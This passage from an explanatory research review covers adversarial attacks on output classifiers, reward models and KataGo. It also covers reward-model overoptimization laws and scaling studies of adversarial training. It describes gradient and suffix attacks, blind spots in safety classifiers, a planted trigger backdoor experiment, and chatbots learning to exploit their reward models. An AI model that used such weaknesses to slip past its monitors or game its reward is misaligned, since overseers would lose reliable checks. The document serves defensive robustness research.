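| None | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Random edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-chosen replacements | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Changes to internal numbers | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
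| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| All four combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Training on an attack helped most against that same attack. It nearly eliminated the effect of inserted sentences, and it made random edits and gradient-chosen replacements much harder. The replacements suggested by a language model are the best test of transfer, because none of the models in the table had trained on them. They still succeeded at least 96% of the time, although attacking the combined model took about 70% more edits.

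Training a reranker against one attack sometimes made it more vulnerable to another. Training on inserted sentences cut that attack's success rate from 21.1% to 0.2%, but raised the success rate of gradient-chosen replacements from 97.9% to 100% and reduced the number of edits they needed. Training on random edits made a reranker slightly more vulnerable to inserted sentences. A developer who tested only the attack used in training would have missed both increases in vulnerability.

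The success rates are high partly because the search was large. For each text, it could score 256 candidates at each of up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 in total. Tamber and colleagues allowed this many because smaller searches had exaggerated the benefit of retraining. With a retriever, for example, retraining seemed to reduce attack success much more when the search was limited to 128 steps with fewer candidates. The number of edits is therefore a better measure of progress here than the success rate. The retraining did little harm to ordinary performance, unlike the nine rounds in Go. The combined reward model's average accuracy on ordinary comparisons was 62.9%, compared with 63.3% without the training, and the combined retriever and reranker improved slightly.

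Tamber and colleagues also tested reward models against an opponent that learns. A chatbot trained to earn high scores from a reward model may find answers that score well without being good, so it acts much like an adversary trained against a fixed victim. The researchers trained chatbots with 8 billion parameters, using either an ordinary reward model or one that had undergone the combined retraining, and had another language model compare their answers. Under the weaker of two limits on how far training could change the chatbot, the judge preferred the chatbot trained with the retrained reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the other chatbot in 42.6%, with the rest tied. Under the stronger limit, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. These differences suggest that retraining made the reward model somewhat harder to exploit, but the comparisons measured the quality of the chatbots' answers,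 not how many blind spots the reward model still had.

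## How far the Go result carries over to output classifiers

The attacks on KataGo refute the general claim that a skilled enough system has no blind spots an adversary can afford to find. One counterexample is enough for that. Predicting that output classifiers will keep such blind spots as they improve takes a longer argument:

1. Go favours robustness, because the rules settle every game, self-play trains a program against an opponent that is trying to beat it, and the best programs play far better than people.
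2. Go programs nevertheless had blind spots that took less computation to find than the programs had taken to train.
3. Output classifiers have no advantage over Go programs that would remove such blind spots.
4. Therefore greater capability alone will not remove blind spots from output classifiers.

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo for a similar reason. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would suggest that many other systems are vulnerable too. But they accepted that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, in which case the result would reveal little about other systems.

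The argument's best-supported premise is that blind spots take little computation to find and exploit. Training the cyclic adversary took far less computation than training KataGo, and people who had studied the attack could then repeat it without a computer's help.

### Whether Go favours robustness

Nobody can compute perfect play in a game as large as Go, so KataGo was certain to have weaknesses. Self-play was one reason to hope they would be hard to find. Another was an argument, cited by Wang and colleagues, that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, and a program learning it by self-play can switch from rock to paper to scissors and back without ever becoming hard to beat. If strong Go had no such cycles, KataGo's strength would have protected it. The adversary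 that beat KataGo and lost to novices showed that some cycles remain.

Self-play may have caused the Go AI's weakness. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post about the attack, Wang's team reported that some researchers consider it "textbook level material" that simple self-play fails to produce unexploitable strategies. Developers usually train output classifiers on labelled text rather than through self-play, and they can include text from people trying to evade a classifier.

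But self-play is only one way to end up with too few examples of something. Image classifiers learn from labelled pictures and still have adversarial examples. HaloGuard's early reliance on the prompt also came from its labelled examples. Labelled data avoids the self-play problem of both players making the same mistake, but it leaves gaps wherever nobody thought to collect examples.

Testing other training methods could help show how much of KataGo's vulnerability comes from self-play. Wang and colleagues suggest counterfactual regret minimisation, which repeatedly adjusts a strategy towards choices that would have done better. Programs using it have beaten professional poker players. It is difficult to use in very large games, though related methods have worked in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which takes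 more computation. If a program of KataGo's strength trained in one of these ways were much harder to exploit, the Go result would be weaker evidence about classifiers.

Go also favours the attacker more than a chatbot does. The adversary can use well over a hundred moves to steer the game towards a ring of stones, and if the Go program misjudges that one ring, it loses the game. A single chatbot request leaves much less room to steer, although a long conversation restores some of it. The attacker also needs many answers to get past the classifier before the result is useful.

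### In what sense KataGo is superhuman

The argument also depends on KataGo being far better than people, which the attack led some to doubt. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program can't be superhuman if strong human players reliably beat it. Kellin Pelrine, who reliably beat KataGo, was a 6-dan amateur, roughly comparable to an international master in chess.

One commenter objected that the humans were using a strategy that a computer had found with perhaps 7% to 14% as much computation as KataGo's training took. The post's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that nobody credits the computer when a prepared opening beats Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. The commenter answered that if someone had queried a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times to find that opening, it would be unclear who had really won.

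The disagreement is mostly about the word "superhuman". KataGo is superhuman in the average case, against opponents who try to play good Go, but not in the worst case. The argument about classifiers needs only the average-case sense, because it is about whether average-case skill brings robustness. If "superhuman" meant that no person could beat the program by any method, superhuman programs would be robust against people by definition, and we could learn nothing from the attack about the link between skill and robustness.

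A rating based on results against one opponent can overstate a player's general skill. The cyclic adversary won 3.5% of its games against the Go program ELF OpenGo without further training. Wang's team calculated that a player with that record against the world's top-ranked human would have a rating of about 3,245, which would rank them among the best 250 players. But a weak amateur on the team beat the same adversary.

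A July 2026 match in Seoul bears on the separate question of how large KataGo's average-case advantage is. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to defeat KataGo, which overlooks the earlier wins with the cyclic attack. The terms also favored Shin. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, he started each game with two extra stones, which gave him a lead of about 18.5 points and an estimated 99% chance of winning the last game. He had five hours for each game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds.

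KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards and could not calculate during Shin's turns, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. Shin lost the first game after a slight mistake at move 90, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. Lee Sedol, the professional who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016, similarly recalls in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* that he lost to an AI program even with two extra stones, and barely won when it had 20 seconds a move and he had unlimited time.

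Shin avoided fights and protected his early lead, and nothing in these reports suggests that he exploited a blind spot. In the second game, he chose an opening called the Flying Dagger, which Go programs misplayed until their developers corrected the weakness. But according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he chose it to settle a large part of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up.

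The match suggests that KataGo's advantage over the best human, at 20 seconds a move, may be no more than about two stones. With only three games, though, a 95% confidence interval for Shin's chance of winning such a game runs from about 9% to 99%. Still, the world's best player needed a two-stone head start to win, while Pelrine had beaten a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones. This fits a program that is stronger than people in ordinary play but has a large blind spot.

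### The value network as a classifier

KataGo's value network is the part most like an output classifier. It learned from positions labelled with the result of the game, much as a classifier learns from text labelled harmful or harmless. The cyclic attack produces a position that the network mislabels, and KataGo then plays elsewhere instead of saving its stones. Similarly, an application lets an answer through when the classifier gives it a low score.

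Wang and colleagues also measured how far KataGo's predictions were from the final result, using a score that penalises confident mistakes most. In games that the adversary won, the error stayed well above its level in ordinary self-play for most of the game and came close to that level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

This kind of mistake is hard to correct by lowering the threshold. If a classifier gave a harmful answer a score of 0.49 and blocked at 0.5, a slightly lower threshold would catch it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% in positions that it went on to lose. A classifier that was equally confident in its blind spots would score some harmful answers below 0.01, and a threshold low enough to block them would probably also block many harmless ones.

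The comparison is limited because KataGo's search can partly correct its value network's mistakes, whereas many classifiers make a single pass over the text. The value network also had to follow connections across a whole board to judge a ring, and there's no reason to expect the same computation to matter in text. The general pattern might still carry over, where a network learns a shortcut that works on nearly all its training examples but fails on a rare kind of input.

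### Access, retraining and the cost of caution

The Go attackers could query a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked, but a chatbot provider can limit requests, close accounts and replace the classifier. These measures could make it impractical to train an adversary by trial and error, especially if the attacker sees only whether an answer passed. This difference in access is the best reason to expect a deployed classifier to be harder to exploit than KataGo was.

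Limits on access leave the blind spots in place, however. An answer that the classifier wrongly considers harmless triggers no block, so a rule that closes accounts after repeated blocks can stop an attacker only while their attempts are failing. The classifier also stays fixed between updates, as KataGo did during an attack. Anyone can run a classifier whose weights are public, and Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could develop an attack on an open system and use it on a closed one, as Pelrine did when he used the cyclic attack on programs he had not studied. The automated adversary transferred much less well. How much protection secrecy gives will therefore depend on how many blind spots classifiers share.

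Retraining is a smaller difference between the two cases, because KataGo's developers also retrained their program. New adversaries still found ways to attack rings. But Wang and colleagues noticed that each gain in win rate took more computation against the retrained program than against the original. They thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could make KataGo require too much computation to exploit. A provider can also retrain its classifier, but only after learning that an attack exists.

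The attacker's text must also remain useful, which rules out many attacks that would otherwise work against the classifier. The Go adversary faced no such limit, because a strange move in Go is still legal.

The classifier has the harder task in two other respects. Every finished Go game has an exact result, so a developer can generate unlimited training data with correct labels. The labels used to train a classifier depend on policy and can be wrong, so the classifier can learn a blind spot directly from them. This cannot happen to a program trained on the results of finished games.

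A Go program that is 30 points ahead can also play cautiously, because an unnecessary defensive move loses only a few points and doesn't change who wins. This caution may have protected the early version of KataGo. An output classifier can't be cautious in the same way, by blocking anything unfamiliar, because of its limit on false positives. If a provider can wrongly block only one harmless answer in 2,000, the classifier has to let through nearly all unusual but harmless text, along with any harmful text it can't tell apart from it.

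The third premise is therefore too strong. Providers have advantages over KataGo's developers, but none of these comes from making the classifier more capable, and most make blind spots harder to find or use without removing them.

### When the guarded model is the adversary

Limits on access to a classifier no longer apply when the adversary is the model it is supposed to check. A chatbot trained against a reward model is already such an adversary. Howe and colleagues compare the chatbot to a student and the reward model to its teacher, and expect the student to satisfy the letter of the teacher's judgements rather than their spirit. The same could happen if a developer trained a model on an output classifier's scores, for example to reduce the number of blocked answers.

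The student receives numerical scores and can try as many answers as the training run allows. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so if some harmful answers get good scores, the student can learn to write them without intending to deceive and without anyone having searched for a blind spot.

Gao and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on the gold model's preferences. They then selected or trained for answers that a proxy rated highly, and tracked how the gold score changed.

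They used two methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. For both, they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score follows

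best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are positive constants fitted separately for each method. The α term describes the improvement from optimising against the proxy, and the β term describes the growing loss from exploiting its mistakes. Setting the slope to zero shows that the gold score for best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), and it returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the score returns to its starting value at e (about 2.7) times that distance. Past the peak, the proxy score can keep rising while the answers get worse.

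The constants changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. With larger proxies, the gold score rose higher before declining. As an invented example, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2. Best-of-n then peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this distance corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. If a larger proxy halves β, the peak moves to d = 5 with a gain of 2.5, and reaching it would take about 200 billion answers. A better scorer can therefore make the decline impractical to reach by simple sampling. But reinforcement learning can move a model a long way without drawing 200 billion answers for each request, and its gold score also eventually declines.

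Larger students gained less from the optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was very similar to that of smaller students, and their gold scores peaked at a similar distance from the original model. Gao and colleagues also tried penalising the student for moving away from the original model. This raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score.

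*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same shape in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences between answers, with no separate reward model. Verdicts from the language model GPT-4 replaced the gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these verdicts with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as an answer's length, but correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without giving an explicit law for its effect. A developer therefore can't use their formulas to calculate how much more data would postpone the decline by a given amount.

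These experiments support the Go result in one respect, since a learner with free access to a fixed scorer found the scorer's mistakes without being told to look for them. They also complicate the argument, because a larger scorer withstood more optimisation. None of the experiments used an output classifier with a threshold, and the gold score itself came from a model. In practice, a classifier used to train a model is a poor final check on that model. Another classifier is safer only if it does not share the first one's blind spots.

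### Predictions that an experiment could refute

The Go result gives testable predictions about classifiers if the experimenter fixes the false positive rate and gives the attacker the same access the Go adversaries had. The attacker must also be competent, which the experimenter can check by testing whether the same method finds planted blind spots.

The main prediction is about how much computation an attack needs. Suppose a developer trains three classifiers on the same kind of data with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation, and an attacker trains a new adversary against each. If the Go result carries over, each adversary will need much less computation than its classifier, even as ordinary accuracy improves. The prediction fails if the attacker's computation, as a percentage of the classifier's, climbs steadily with size, say from 10% to 100% to 1,000%. A constant percentage would be consistent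 with the Go result but would still help the defender, because each larger classifier would take ten times as much computation to attack. The classifiers should all be fully trained, because the Go transformer's brief training made the attack on it seem to need a relatively large amount of computation.

Retraining a classifier on the failures an adversary found should stop that adversary, but a new one should still be able to find related failures. If new adversaries with the same budget found almost nothing after a few rounds of retraining, and different search methods gave the same result, classifiers would be easier to repair than KataGo was.

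If blind spots come from missing training examples, those that remain should be kinds of text that were rare in training, and classifiers trained on similar data should share many of them. An experimenter could remove one kind of harmful text from the training data and measure whether an adversary finds that gap sooner than others. If the adversary doesn't, or if attacks on one classifier almost never work on another, the explanation probably doesn't carry over from Go to output classifiers.

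Finally, if the Go result carries over, classifiers should be confident when they are wrong. To test this, the attacker has to keep lowering the score after the text has passed, since a search that stops at the threshold will collect borderline cases. If the attacker can't push harmful, still useful answers much below the threshold, then lowering the threshold slightly would block them with a small, acceptable increase in false positives, and the comparison with KataGo's value network would be misleading.

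## Measuring whether larger classifiers have fewer blind spots

Howe and colleagues have already run much of this experiment on simpler text classifiers than the ones that guard chatbots. They trained classifiers of many sizes, attacked them, retrained them on the failures and attacked them again. Increasing size alone did not reliably protect the classifiers. Retraining helped at every size, and larger classifiers learned more from each example.

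### How a scaling study works

A scaling study compares models on the same task that differ as little as possible except in size. If the larger models were also trained on better data, the effect of size couldn't be separated from the effect of the data. Howe and colleagues mainly used Pythia, an open family of language models all trained on the same set of about 300 billion tokens. They replaced the part of each model that predicts the next token with one that classifies text, producing classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They also used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. These are much stronger for their size but less comparable with one another, because Alibaba has not published the training data and the smallest model was probably trained on more of it than the others.

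The researchers then vary attack compute and defence compute separately, because two classifiers that look equally robust after a short attack may differ widely after a long one.

Results usually go on logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. A power law y = c·x^b becomes a straight line there, because log y = log c + b log x. If the slope b is 0.5, making x a hundred times larger makes y ten times larger. An attack success rate cannot follow a power law all the way up, since it stops at 100%. Howe and colleagues therefore fit a line to the odds of success:

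log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) = a log κ + b

Here ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the attack compute, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. With an invented slope of a = 0.5, an attack that succeeds 1% of the time would succeed about 9% of the time with 100 times the compute, and 50% of the time with 10,000 times. An attacker gains less from extra compute when the slope is lower.

The unit used to measure attack compute also matters, because each step of an attack runs the classifier and so takes more compute on a larger one, even if the larger one is just as easy to fool. To correct for this, Howe and colleagues divide attack compute by the compute used for pretraining, the model's original training. In the Pythia family, compute per attack step and pretraining compute are both proportional to the number of parameters, so a given number of attack steps is the same share of pretraining compute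 at every size.

### Size without adversarial training

Howe and colleagues trained each classifier on 20,000 ordinary examples of one task. Four of the six tasks used real emails, film reviews or conversations, and the other two used simple text the researchers generated. The last column of the table refers to the gradient-guided attack.

| Task | What the classifier decides | Accuracy before attack, smallest and largest Pythia model | Does extra attack compute help less against larger Pythia models? |
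|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0%, 99.0% | Generally |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1%, 95.5% | Generally |
| Helpful | Which of two conversations has the more helpful assistant | 60.9%, 60.9% | Generally |
| Harmless | Which of two conversations has the more harmless assistant | 59.4%, 68.8% | Generally |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5%, 99.5% | Little difference |
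| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6%, 96.0% | Little difference |

All three attacks added meaningless tokens to the end of the text. RandomToken tried up to 1,280 random strings, GCG used the classifier's gradients, and BEAST built up a longer string by beam search.

At a fixed attack budget, the benefit of size depended on the task. On IMDB film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, it succeeded more often against a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference on WordLength, although the larger models were more accurate before the attack. Among the Qwen2.5 classifiers, size seemed to help on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and the result on Helpful was unclear. The differences between sizes were smaller than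 in the Pythia family, which Howe and colleagues attributed partly to the narrower range of sizes and Qwen2.5's very large training set.

Models of every size classified at least 98% of ordinary emails correctly, so their accuracy did not predict the spam result. The Harmless task most closely resembles the work of an output classifier, but its results are harder to interpret. No model reached 75% accuracy on it, where guessing gives 50%, so many of the correct verdicts were probably close calls that an attack could easily reverse. GCG ran for only two steps on this task, compared with ten on Spam, because a longer attack would have succeeded too often to show differences between model sizes.

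Howe and colleagues found one steady improvement with size, which was that larger Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests more reliably under attack. These models had already gone through safety training, and the researchers think the larger ones had simply learned more from it.

Attack success rose smoothly with attack compute against classifiers of every size. Larger Pythia classifiers took more steps to fool, while Qwen2.5 classifiers of different sizes took about the same number. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers therefore took more compute to attack mainly because each step used more. The broad trend in the table had exceptions. For example, extra compute helped BEAST more against larger Pythia spam classifiers than against smaller ones.

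### Size with adversarial training

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues used GCG to attack 200 training examples and added the results to a pool. They then trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary text. The attack grew from 8 steps in the early rounds to 64 in the last. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for classifiers of every size. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved.

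Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more total compute. Training on one example takes about ten times as much compute if the model is ten times as large, so the larger model would have to reach the same robustness with a tenth as many examples to match the smaller model's total compute. The larger models did learn faster, but not by enough to offset the extra compute per example. All sizes improved at about the same rate, so the larger models kept any advantage they had at the start but didn't increase it.

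Classifiers trained against GCG also resisted some new attacks, namely GCG with twice as many steps and BEAST, a weaker attack. The benefit against BEAST did not depend on classifier size.

When the attack moved the inserted tokens to 90% of the way through the text, the larger Pythia spam classifiers kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens were at the start, no size resisted the attack reliably, although this test used only one training run per size. The classifiers had learned something narrower than ignoring gibberish anywhere in an email, as a person could, and extra size broadened it only a little. Similarly, after retraining, KataGo could handle the rings it had encountered but lost to larger ones.

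### When attacker and defender both spend more

Howe and colleagues also measured how much compute an attack needs to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. For each classifier size, plotting attack compute against defence compute on logarithmic axes gives a roughly straight line. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the defence compute forces the attacker to double theirs. Every slope they measured was below 1, so at any fixed classifier size, the attacker gains if both sides double their compute.

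They do not report the slopes as numbers, so this example assumes a slope of 0.7. Doubling the defence compute then multiplies the attack compute required for a 2% success rate by 2^0.7, or about 1.6. An attacker who also doubles their compute has about 23% more than they need, so their success rate rises above 2%. The gap widens as both sides use more compute. Using 100 times as much defence compute multiplies the required attack compute by only about 25, and multiplying the required attack compute by 100 takes about 720 times as much defence compute.

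The lines for larger classifiers lie further up and to the left, so the attacker needs more compute to overcome the same amount of defence compute. To continue the invented example, suppose that a classifier ten times as large takes five times as much compute to attack after the same amount of adversarial training. If a defender increases both the size and the defence compute tenfold, the attack then takes 25 times as much compute, because each change multiplies the compute required by five. Howe and colleagues conclude that defenders could eventually win if the trend continues as classifiers get larger. More efficient ways of producing training examples might also make the lines steeper.

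These lines show how costs grow but not who pays more in total. The defender pays for adversarial training once, while the attacker pays for each text and, at a 2% success rate, needs about 50 texts on average for one success. The comparison also leaves out the defender's cost for the larger model. A company that starts from a free open model avoids most of the pretraining cost but still pays more to screen every answer.

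### How the cost of defence grows with size

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) used the Pythia data released by Howe and colleagues to ask a narrower question: how much defence compute does it take to reduce the attack success rate to 10%, and how does that amount grow with classifier size? Canale registered the method and the decision rule before looking at any results.

The data covered eight model sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs per size on the spam task. The compute total included the search for attacked examples as well as the training. A run reached the target when the success rate of a 128-step GCG attack was 10% or less at two consecutive checks and ordinary accuracy was within two points of its starting value. All 16 runs reached the target.

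The defence compute the classifiers needed grew roughly as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% confidence interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. The largest classifier had about 342 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it needed about 33 times (342^0.60) as much defence compute. Pretraining compute grew 342-fold over the same range, so defence compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute at the smallest size to 0.03% at the largest.

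Defending the smallest model took about 4 × 10^16 operations, or 0.3% of the roughly 1.4 × 10^19 used to pretrain it. Defending the largest classifier in this analysis took about 1.4 × 10^18 operations, or 0.03% of its 4.7 × 10^21. The larger classifier therefore took more compute to defend, but a smaller share of its pretraining compute. Larger classifiers would make the target easier to reach for a developer whose safety budget grows in line with model size, but harder for one whose budget is fixed.

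The number of training examples needed fell as N^−0.42, so the largest classifier needed about a twelfth as many as the smallest. Each example took about 342 times as much compute to process, so the total compute needed was about 29 times as much (342 ÷ 12), close to the direct estimate of 33 times. This quantifies Howe and colleagues' observation that larger classifiers need fewer examples but more compute.

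| Task | Exponent (95% interval) | Extra defence compute for a classifier 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) | 16 times |
| IMDB | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.54) | 5 times |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.55) | 6 times |
| WordLength | 0.49 (0.19 to 0.78) | 10 times |

The exponents for the other tasks were also below 1, though Canale counts the WordLength result as undetermined after correcting for the number of analyses. The estimate stayed between 0.47 and 0.66 when the spam target was changed to 5% or 20%, or when any one size was left out.

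Canale's result is compatible with the slopes below 1, which favour the attacker, because the two analyses hold different things fixed. Howe and colleagues' slope describes one classifier as both sides use more compute. Canale compared classifiers of different sizes and always gave the attacker 128 steps. Those steps take more compute on a larger classifier, so the attacker's compute per text also grew about 342-fold from the smallest classifier to the largest, while the defender's grew 33-fold. Howe and colleagues saw the same shift in the defender's favour when they compared the lines for different sizes.

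A real attacker has no reason to stop at 128 steps. When Canale repeated the analysis with test attacks of 32 and 64 steps, the exponent was 0.50 both times, compared with 0.60 for 128 steps. The difference is well within the uncertainty, but if the exponent kept rising with more steps, larger classifiers would have less of an advantage against attackers who run longer attacks. The data do not extend far enough to show whether the exponent keeps rising.

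### Training on a weak attack

The saving also depends on training against a good attack. Some of the released classifiers had trained only on RandomToken's suffixes, and none of these reached the 10% target against GCG at any size or on any task. Their lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%, depending on the task, so Canale could not estimate an exponent.

Training on random tokens probably prepared the classifiers for odd suffixes without exposing them to the particular combinations that gradient search finds. Howe and colleagues found that this training helped small classifiers more than large ones. GCG's success rate against the small ones fell from above 95% to below 75%, while the larger ones improved less. They suspect that the small models had performed so badly at first that even crude training helped. Developers cannot count on size to make up for a weak search during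 training, since the larger models benefited less from it.

Canale found something similar in a second experiment, with Qwen2.5 chat models of five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model had a planted fault that made it give a fixed hostile reply whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. When the safety training included the trigger, between 128 and 256 examples removed the fault at every size. When the training left the trigger out, the fault survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. Canale had planted the fault in a separate component that safety training could counteract but not edit, which may have made it unusually persistent. Even so, the number of examples needed to remove the fault depended far more on whether the developer knew the trigger than on the size of the model.

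### Reward models and guard models

Comparisons of off-the-shelf models are less controlled than the Pythia experiments, and they don't show a consistent benefit from size. Tamber and colleagues attacked three Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Their developer trained them on 26 million comparisons between answers, apparently without adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, and adding an unrelated sentence to a good answer raised the answer's score more often in the larger models. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the largest model was built on a different generation of Llama than the other two. But the result is evidence against a simple rule that larger scorers are more robust.

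*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten open guard models, classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. In both model families represented by two sizes, the smaller model was more accurate on 1,445 prompts.

| Guard model | Overall accuracy | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
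| LlamaGuard-3, 1 billion parameters | 59.9% | 57.6% | 35.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3, 8 billion | 48.4% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 62.4% | 44.9% | 5.7% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 54.7% | 32.2% | 4.1% |

Young calls this inverse scaling and suggests that larger models may memorise more of their training data. For LlamaGuard, the difference could easily come from the two models' different blocking thresholds. The small model blocked 35.9% of the harmless prompts, and about 65% of the test prompts were harmful, so a model that blocks many prompts scores well. One can roughly correct for this by assuming that each model's internal scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width. If the 8-billion-parameter model's threshold were low enough to block the same share of harmless prompts, it would then block about 78% of the harmful ones, compared with the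 small model's 57.6%, which would reverse their ranking.

The same correction leaves the smaller ShieldGemma ahead, with about 45% to the larger one's 38%. But the smaller model's accuracy varied between 48.6% and 69.3% depending on how the instructions around each prompt were worded, a range much wider than the gap between the two sizes. Young did not repeat that check on the larger ShieldGemma.

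The study also used a fixed set of prompts rather than a search that adapted to each classifier. It therefore measured average-case performance on difficult prompts, which can't show which classifier size has fewer blind spots for an attacker to find.

### What an attack costs on larger chat models

Ehghaghi and colleagues put very different attacks on one scale by plotting a risk-compute curve for each. The curve shows how the share of harmful requests for which the attack has succeeded grows with the average number of arithmetic operations spent so far. If the curve rises early, the model takes little compute to attack. They summarise each curve by the compute needed to reach 50% success. The table compares three Qwen2.5 chat models, with compute in trillions of operations per request and success rates after ten steps.

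| Attack | Compute for 50% success at 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters | Increase | Success rate at the smallest and largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 20, 174, 400 | 20 times | 99%, 73% |
| Rewriting by another model | 16, 34, 39 | 2.5 times | 99%, 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 8, 13, 23 | 2.8 times | 99%, 94% |

Increasing model size greatly raised the compute needed for gradient search but did little against attacks that need less compute. The 20-fold increase overstates the gain in robustness, because the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest and each step takes correspondingly more compute. The fall from 99% to 73% after the same number of steps is better evidence that the larger model resisted this attack. However, ten steps is a very short gradient search, and a longer one might have narrowed the difference.

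An attacker can save compute by searching on a smaller model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised suffixes on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and used them on Qwen3-8B. The suffixes worked on 15% of requests, and success levelled off quickly as compute on the small model increased. The compute needed to break one chat model varied about fivefold between categories of harm, so an average would hide the category that needs the least.

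Chat models that refuse requests are not classifiers, but the effect of size may well depend on the type of attack for classifiers too. The Pythia results come from suffix attacks, mainly gradient search, which is the type against which size helped the chat models most.

### Earlier work on images and language

Scaling studies of robustness began with image classifiers. As Howe and colleagues recount, researchers found that more unlabelled training data, deeper networks and wider networks each improved robustness to small changes in an image. Debenedetti and colleagues in 2023 and Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024 then fitted scaling laws relating robustness to the compute spent on adversarial training. Both groups concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem. The work on Pythia and Qwen2.5 extends this approach to text and also scales the attacker's budget, which research on images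 had rarely done.

Earlier evidence on chat models was mixed. In Canale's survey, models trained on human feedback became harder for human testers to break as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while models without that training showed no trend. Another comparison found no link between size and resistance to jailbreaks within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models were also more easily corrupted by harmful examples planted in their training data. The results of the human tests resemble those of the Pythia experiments, where size helped most reliably when combined with training to resist attacks.

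### What could bias the trend

A trend with size can be an artefact if the attack finds a smaller share of the existing failures in larger models. Suppose two classifiers are equally vulnerable, with an exploitable failure on half of all texts. If the search finds 80% of these failures in the small classifier and 40% in the large one, the measured success rates are 40% and 20%, and the larger classifier looks twice as robust. Researchers may also shorten the attack on large models to save money, which has the same effect. Canale recommends planting known failures in classifiers of every size and measuring what share the attack finds. Neither Howe and colleagues nor Canale did this on the Pythia classifiers.

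Changes in the training recipe are a definite problem in the Pythia data. To keep total compute similar, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest classifier 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest only five. For every classifier, the training attack grew from 8 steps in the first round to 64 in the last, so in the fifth round the smallest classifier faced about 13 steps and the largest faced 64. The small classifiers were therefore trained on weak attacks for many rounds, which probably inflated their compute figures and made Canale's exponent too low. The four smallest sizes shared a recipe and had an exponent of 0.25, but the interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to show how large the bias is.

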